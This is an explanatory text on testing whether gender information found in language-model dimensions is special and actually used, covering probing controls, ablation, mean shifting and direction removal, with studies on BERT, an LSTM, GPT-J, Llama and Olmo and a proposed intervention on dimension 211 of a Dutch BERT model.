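For a gender scan, the main risk is that an outlier dimension tracks how common a word is. If male words are more frequent in the training text, such a dimension could separate the classes without encoding gender. The Dutch word counts are not enough to test this because they are capped at 200 occurrences, so we can't tell how frequent the common words are. No cut-off on the capped counts classifies more than 53.5% of the examples correctly, but a cut-off on the full counts might do better. Klein and colleagues could check this by correlating dimension 211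 with the logarithm of each word's full count.

### Testing whether a dimension is special

The most direct test is to repeat the scan on rotated axes. A researcher applies a random rotation to the 9,968 vectors and records the best score among the 768 new dimensions. Repeating this a hundred times gives the range of best scores to expect when the axes are arbitrary. If dimension 211's score of 77% is within the usual range, the dimension is not special, even if it carries some gender information. The comparison is fair because each score, original or rotated, is the best of 768. The full classifier serves as a control because rotation should not change its accuracy.

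Outlier dimensions can distort this test. The largest one in GPT-2 had a variance of about 3,500, and a random rotation would spread that variance over all 768 dimensions, adding about 4.6 to each. The rotated dimensions could then do worse because of this added noise alone. Dividing each original dimension by its standard deviation before rotating prevents this.

An SVM's cut-off can depend on the scale of its input, so the ordinary scan is also worth repeating after standardising the dimensions, without rotating them. If the ranking of the dimensions changes noticeably, the original ranking partly reflected their scale.

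Repeating the scan on models trained from other seeds shows which findings come from the architecture and data rather than from one run. Dimension numbers will not match across seeds, so the comparison should use the accuracy of the best dimension, the shape of the sorted list of scores, and the loss from removing the best dimension. Comparing the gender directions would first require aligning the models with a fitted rotation, as McCann did. The nine Pythia models are public, so anyone could try this comparison across seeds in English without training a model.

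A dimension can pass all these tests and still respond to things other than gender. The simplest way to find out is to list the words with the highest and lowest values in the whole corpus, rather than among the 62 labelled words. If *moeder* and *koningin* share the top of the list with words for places or past-tense verbs, the dimension is not specific to gender. The researcher can also measure how much of the dimension's variance over ordinary text is due to word frequency, position in the sentence or the number of word pieces.

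## Testing whether the model uses a dimension

A probe can detect gender in a dimension that has no effect on the model's predictions. To find out whether the model uses the dimension, a researcher has to change the dimension's values and see whether the predictions change. Klein and colleagues did not do this for dimension 211, but others have done it for sets of dimensions in multilingual BERT, for directions in the English LSTM, and for individual neurons in larger models.

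### Why readable information can go unused

Suppose two dimensions, x₁ and x₂, are both near 1 for male words and near −1 for female words, and the next layer computes a score for *he* over *she* as 2x₁ + 0x₂. A probe on either dimension predicts gender equally well, but changing x₂ has no effect on the output.

A model can also use a dimension on which a probe scores poorly. In the earlier example, where x₁ was gender plus noise and x₂ was the noise alone, a model that recovers gender by computing x₁ − x₂ depends on both dimensions, although a probe on x₂ scores 50%.

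*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, such as word frequency. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's embeddings and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

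The gap also appears in newer models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions that reveal the broader concept a word belongs to also control which words the model predicts. In two Llama models, the directions did both fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, a probe could often read the concept, but changing the vectors along those directions only weakly affected predictions.

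A model's outputs can become less stereotyped while gender becomes easier to extract from its internal representations. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained BERT further with more dropout (randomly switching off units during training), its score on a test of stereotyped outputs improved slightly, from 58.0 to 57.3, where 50 is ideal. Their measure of how easily a probe can extract gender from the last layer also rose, from 23.5 to 24.6.

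A dimension that doesn't affect BERT's word predictions may still affect software that uses the embeddings directly. The experiments below mostly concern those predictions.

### Three ways to change an embedding

The simplest intervention, called ablation, sets the chosen dimensions to zero. The model then computes its output from the altered vector, and the researcher compares this output with the normal one.

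A second method shifts the dimensions towards the other class. The researcher computes the female and male means of each chosen dimension, then adds the difference to a word's value. For a female word, the new value of dimension j is

xⱼ + α(μ_M,ⱼ − μ_F,ⱼ),

where α sets the size of the shift. With α = 1, the shift moves the female mean exactly onto the male mean.

The third method removes a direction. If a linear classifier has the weights w, the new vector is

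x − (w · x / w · w)w,

which gives every word a score of zero along w. INLP repeats this with a newly trained classifier each time. If only one weight in w differs from zero, the formula sets that dimension to zero, so ablating a single dimension is a special case of removing a direction.

The toy table of four words shows how the results differ. *Mother* is (3, 1, 5), *father* is (1, 3, 5), *queen* is (6, 4, 2) and *king* is (4, 6, 2).

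| Intervention | *mother* becomes | *queen* becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Set dimensions 1 and 2 to zero | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Shift dimensions 1 and 2 with α = 1 | (1, 3, 5), the vector for *father* | (4, 6, 2), the vector for *king* |
| Remove the direction (1, −1, 0) | (2, 2, 5) | (5, 5, 2) |

Zeroing the two dimensions and removing the direction both erase the difference between *mother* and *father*, but zeroing also erases everything else in those dimensions. Only shifting produces the vector of the corresponding male word, so it allows the more specific prediction that the model's output should change from one gender to the other.

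### Shifting changes gender where zeroing does nothing

Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing and shifting in multilingual BERT. They ran sentences through the model up to a certain layer, changed some dimensions in the vectors of all words that had the property being studied, and then ran the remaining layers. They did not mask any words, so the unaltered model only had to reproduce its input.

The first measure, the error rate, is the share of words that the model failed to reproduce. The second is the share of all predictions that had the right dictionary form but the wrong value of the property. If the input was *rojo* ("red", masculine), for example, *roja* would count as the right word with the wrong gender, while *azul* ("blue") would count only towards the error rate.

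For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 dimensions with the largest difference between class means gave the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases. The total error rate was 49%, so three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing the same dimensions produced no gender changes and an error rate of 1%.

Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use these dimensions. Shifting the dimensions at the bottom of the ranking had no effect on the output, so the effect of shifting depended on which dimensions were chosen.

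The result concerns grammatical gender, which Spanish assigns to nouns for objects as well as people. It shows that multilingual BERT uses these dimensions to choose between masculine and feminine forms, but not how the model distinguishes *mother* from *father*.

Zeroing dimensions was ineffective for most of the properties tested. The researchers could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as *and* or *if*, and once 600 to 700 dimensions had been zeroed, it often produced meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked dimensions worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

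Zeroing a dimension can give misleading results. It removes evidence for one gender without adding evidence for the other, so the model may still identify the word from the remaining dimensions. This probably matters a great deal when the task is to reproduce a visible word. Other dimensions can also compensate for the loss if they carry the same information.

Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a dimension. If a dimension averages −1 for female words and 1 for male words, zero is halfway between them. If the averages are 10 and 12, zero is far outside the normal range on the female side, and later layers may treat it as an extreme female value or respond in some unrelated way. Setting the dimension to its overall average, 11, avoids this problem, but setting many dimensions to their averages may still produce a combination that did not occur in training.

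Shifting can also produce unusual values. Antverg and Belinkov used α = 8 for the highest-ranked dimension and smaller values for lower-ranked ones. On a dimension with a separation of 1.48, like dimension 211, α = 8 would be a shift of nearly 12 standard deviations. They chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12, because smaller shifts changed fewer words as intended and larger ones caused more unrelated errors. The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to drastic changes in these dimensions, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary differences in their values matter.

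### Which rankings find the dimensions in use

Antverg and Belinkov repeated the shifts with dimensions ranked by a linear probe's weights, by the Gaussian probe's greedy search, and by the difference between class means. The table shows how often the shifts under each ranking produced the right Spanish word with the wrong gender. Shifting more dimensions than the number shown brought little improvement.

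| Ranking | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe's weights | 29% (50 dimensions) | 29% (50) | 26% (130) |
| Gaussian probe | 25% (80) | 31% (50) | 16% (110) |
| Difference of means | 37% (50) | 33% (30) | 35% (60) |

The difference of means did best in all three layers and in most of the other tests on multilingual BERT. But it had usually come third when the researchers measured how well a classifier could read a property from the selected dimensions. The dimensions that work best for a probe are therefore not always those that most influence the output.

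However, the test favours this ranking because each shift is proportional to the difference between the class means, so ranking by that difference selects the dimensions that the intervention will move furthest. A fairer comparison would shift every selected dimension by the same number of standard deviations. This ranking also had a higher error rate than the other two, which suggests that it selects dimensions the model also uses for other purposes. In XLM-R, the linear probe's ranking did about as well.

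An informal experiment on whole directions supports the same conclusion. In a blog post, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested gender directions in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using sentence pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". He replaced the component of one sentence's internal vector along the gender direction with the other sentence's. If the direction captured the gender information the model uses, the probability of *pink* should have changed to match the other sentence's.

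Directions from ordinary probes mostly failed this test. A 2022 method by Ravfogel and colleagues looks for the single direction whose removal most harms a classifier. The direction it found did fairly well and even worked on some French sentences. According to a later comment on the post, the difference between class means gives nearly the same direction with much less computation.

Ordinary probes did better in the smaller GPT-2, so their failure in GPT-J does not generalize to all models. Fabien later reported that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks. A direction can therefore control the output in simple sentence pairs without accounting for the model's gender bias elsewhere.

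### Removing gender directions from the LSTM

Van der Wal and colleagues used INLP to test whether the gender information in their LSTM's input embeddings affects later processing. They removed up to ten directions, one at a time, from the model's embeddings after epoch 1 and after epoch 40.

The downstream bias test uses 276 sentence templates and 54 occupations. One template gives "A man is playing the guitar", "A woman is playing the guitar" and "A janitor is playing the guitar". The bias score for *janitor* is the average similarity of its sentences to the *man* sentences minus their average similarity to the *woman* sentences. Similarity is the cosine between the LSTM's final hidden states, so the test measures the model's internal vectors for whole sentences rather than its word predictions.

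In the fully trained model, an occupation's score along the gender direction of the input embeddings correlated at about 0.6 with its downstream score. INLP was applied to the embeddings to test whether this link was causal. Three steps greatly reduced average downstream bias, while the model predicted text almost as well as before. The similarities between occupation words and gendered words also changed little. From the fourth step onwards, its text predictions got worse.

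The intervention worked much better after epoch 40 than after epoch 1. The fully trained model had more bias before the removal but much less after it, with an average score just above 0.01. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to gender information becoming more concentrated in the gender unit, which makes it easier to remove without damaging anything else.

General damage to the embeddings probably doesn't explain the drop in bias. If the embeddings varied equally in all 650 dimensions, removing three random directions would reduce their variance by less than 0.5%. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this kind of damage by removing as many randomly chosen directions as they removed in the real intervention. The same control would be useful here.

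The researchers followed four occupations with a strong female bias (*receptionist*, *nurse*, *librarian* and *therapist*) and four with a strong male bias (*mechanic*, *engineer*, *scientist* and *architect*). In the input embeddings, the first step greatly reduced the female bias but increased the male bias. It took a few more steps for both to be clearly lower. This fits the finding that the gender unit mainly marks female words, while information about male words is more spread out.

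Downstream, however, the first step reduced mainly the male bias, and reducing both took more than two steps. Van der Wal and colleagues say they have "no satisfying explanation" for this. Eight occupations are also a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their strong bias on both measures, so the other 46 might behave differently. Someone who removed only one direction and checked only the embeddings could be wrong about which group of occupations had changed most downstream.

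The experiment shows that the LSTM uses the gender information in its input embeddings, but it does not isolate the gender unit. Each INLP step removes a weighted combination of dimensions, even if the gender unit has most of the weight in the first step. Setting only the gender unit to its average value, and then removing only the gender information in the other 649 dimensions, would show how much of the effect comes from the unit.

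### Gender neurons in larger models

Most recent interventions target neurons in a Transformer's feed-forward layers rather than embedding dimensions. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether such interventions can remove gender stereotypes without damaging a model's knowledge of words like *woman* and *sister*.

The benchmark has 91,490 English prompts, and the experiments used 6,992 of them. A factual prompt contains a word that determines gender, as in "The sister is nice, isn't", which should continue with *she*. A stereotypical prompt contains a word like *nurse* instead. Other prompts should continue with a name, a gender or a noun.

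Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to stereotypical answers. This method raises a neuron's value from zero to its actual level in small steps, measures how sensitive the answer is to the neuron at each step, and adds up the results. They then disabled the top 10 or 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. The table shows how often each model still preferred the expected answer, which is the stereotype when the prompt is stereotypical.

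| Intervention | Llama, stereotypical | Llama, factual | Olmo, stereotypical | Olmo, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 100% | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| 10 neurons set to zero | 77.5% | 98.9% | 65.0% | 97.3% |
| 50 neurons set to zero | 52.5% | 89.6% | 66.3% | 93.4% |
| 50 neurons set to their average | 68.8% | 98.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |

Zeroing 50 neurons made both models less stereotypical but also worse at factual gender. Zeroing random neurons in Llama had no significant effect, so the choice of neurons matters. When the researchers zeroed only neurons that contributed to stereotypical answers and not to factual ones, Llama's preferred answers did not change. The effect evidently came from neurons that contributed to both kinds of answer.

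Zeroing rarely replaced one gender with the other. With 50 neurons zeroed, Llama gave a neutral answer such as *they* or *person* to 30% of the stereotypical prompts, up from none, while the share of answers with the opposite gender fell slightly. In a separate test on Olmo, zeroing just five neurons made pronouns less likely and verbs more likely where a pronoun belonged, so some of the apparent reduction in bias came from worse grammar.

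The replacement value also matters. Setting the 50 neurons to their average did less damage than setting them to zero in Llama, but not in Olmo, where it lowered factual accuracy from 98.9% to 73.1%.

The 50 neurons are about 0.01% of the roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama still answered nearly 90% of the factual prompts correctly without them, so other components must also carry gender information. Veloso and Schütze also looked for the smallest networks of connections that preserve at least 80% of a model's performance on each task. Even a network with less than 1% of Llama's connections has thousands of them.

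*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds gender in a small share of a model's neurons, typically under 0.5%, and mostly in the early layers. Disabling the masculine, feminine and gender-neutral neurons it identified steered the models' output. The method selects neurons tied to one gender category rather than to general language patterns, so the count leaves out neurons that serve several purposes. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5% would still be about 2,300 neurons.

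None of these counts applies directly to BERT's 768 output dimensions, which are less likely than neurons to have distinct roles.

### A gender feature learned from gradients

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, looked for gender in a model's weights instead of its embeddings. They started from sentences in which a name determines a masked pronoun, such as *she* in a sentence about Alice explaining something as best she could. For each sentence, they computed how training would adjust the weights to make *she* more likely, and did the same for *he*. Subtracting one set of adjustments from the other removes what they have in common and leaves mainly the part related to gender.

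They then trained a small network to compress the adjustments for a sentence into a single number h, between −1 and 1, and to expand h into a change for every weight. Adding a multiple of this change to the model alters its gender preference. The method changes the embeddings and all the layers, but not the final part that predicts words.

In seven models, h correlated at 0.91 or higher with the gender of the pronoun. It was usually near zero for neutral words, which the network had not seen in training, although the separation was less clear in some models. By varying h and the size of the change, Drechsel and Herbold could make BERT favour female pronouns, favour male ones, or treat the two more equally. Being able to shift the model's preference in both directions is stronger evidence than a loss of performance after zeroing.

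Drechsel and Herbold built their network with only one number in the middle, and that number is part of their tool, not the language model. The change it produces can affect weights in every layer, so the single number does not mean that the model stores gender in one place. Their results show that one adjustable quantity is enough to control much of a model's gender preference, but not whether that preference depends on few weights or many.

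Combining the method with INLP reduced bias more than using either alone, on average across two benchmarks and seven models. Each apparently left some bias that the other could remove.

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) applies the same technique to German articles. It trains a separate network for each contrast, such as *der* and *die* in the nominative. It also adds examples of all other combinations of gender and case, for which the weights should not change. Such examples would also help keep an intervention on Dutch gender from altering other aspects of grammar.

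### The Dutch sentence test changes nothing in the model

In Klein and colleagues' profession test of 5,148 sentences, the profession's gender score matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that went against it. The match rate was 9% for women in male-dominated professions when the job title had no feminine suffix. The test uses all 768 dimensions and changes none of them, so it shows what a classifier can read from the vectors, not how the model uses them. BERT also predicts each word from the last-layer vector at that word's own position, so a profession's vector can fail to reflect the subject's gender even if the model would predict the right pronoun later in the sentence.

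### An intervention on dimension 211

A last-layer vector affects only the prediction at its own position, so changing dimension 211 in the vector for *moeder* cannot affect the prediction of a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. The intervention has to change the vector at the position where the model predicts a gendered word. A suitable sentence would be *Mijn moeder is ziek, dus zij blijft thuis* ("My mother is ill, so she stays at home"), with *zij* masked. The singular verb *blijft* rules out the other meaning of *zij*, "they".

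Klein and colleagues found dimension 211 on visible nouns, so the first step is to check that it also carries gender information at masked pronouns. A researcher would collect the vectors at those pronouns, compute the mean of each dimension after female and after male nouns, and test the cut-off on sentences with different nouns.

The researcher would then shift dimension 211 by the difference between the two means and record the change in

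L = ln(P(*zij*)/P(*hij*)).

Shifting all 768 dimensions in the same way gives a total for comparison. Suppose *zij* is initially nine times as likely as *hij* (L = 2.2) and the full shift reverses the odds (L = −2.2). If shifting dimension 211 alone lowers L to 2.0, it accounts for 0.2 of the total change of 4.4, or about 5%. *Zij* would still be more than seven times as likely as *hij*, so counting only changed predictions would miss the effect.

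A share of 5% could still be notable. If the model's preference changed fastest along the difference between the means, each dimension's share would roughly equal its share of that difference's squared length, which was about 1.5% for the best of 768 arbitrary axes in the earlier estimate. The gradient of L gives an approximate share for every dimension at once, so the researcher could rank all 768 and see whether dimension 211 is near the top. The researcher could then check the leading dimensions by actually shifting them, using α = 1 to keep the values realistic.

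Several comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- Shifting all dimensions except 211 would show whether the model can do without it. If L changes almost as much as with the full shift, dimension 211 is dispensable.
- Shifting the five best dimensions together would show whether a small group has a large effect even if each member has little.
- Shifting random dimensions by the same number of standard deviations would show how much any disturbance of that size changes L.
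- Masking words unrelated to gender, such as verbs, would show whether the shift damages other predictions.

To test whether the model uses gender information in the vector for *moeder* itself, the researcher would have to change that vector in an earlier layer, before attention passes the information to the pronoun's position. The best dimension in that layer may not be 211, so each layer would need its own scan.

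Repeating the intervention at several checkpoints would connect it to the original question of how gender develops during training. The full classifier's accuracy levels off around epoch 20. If shifting the dimensions began to affect pronouns only later, that would mean the classifier could read gender before the model used it to choose between *hij* and *zij*.
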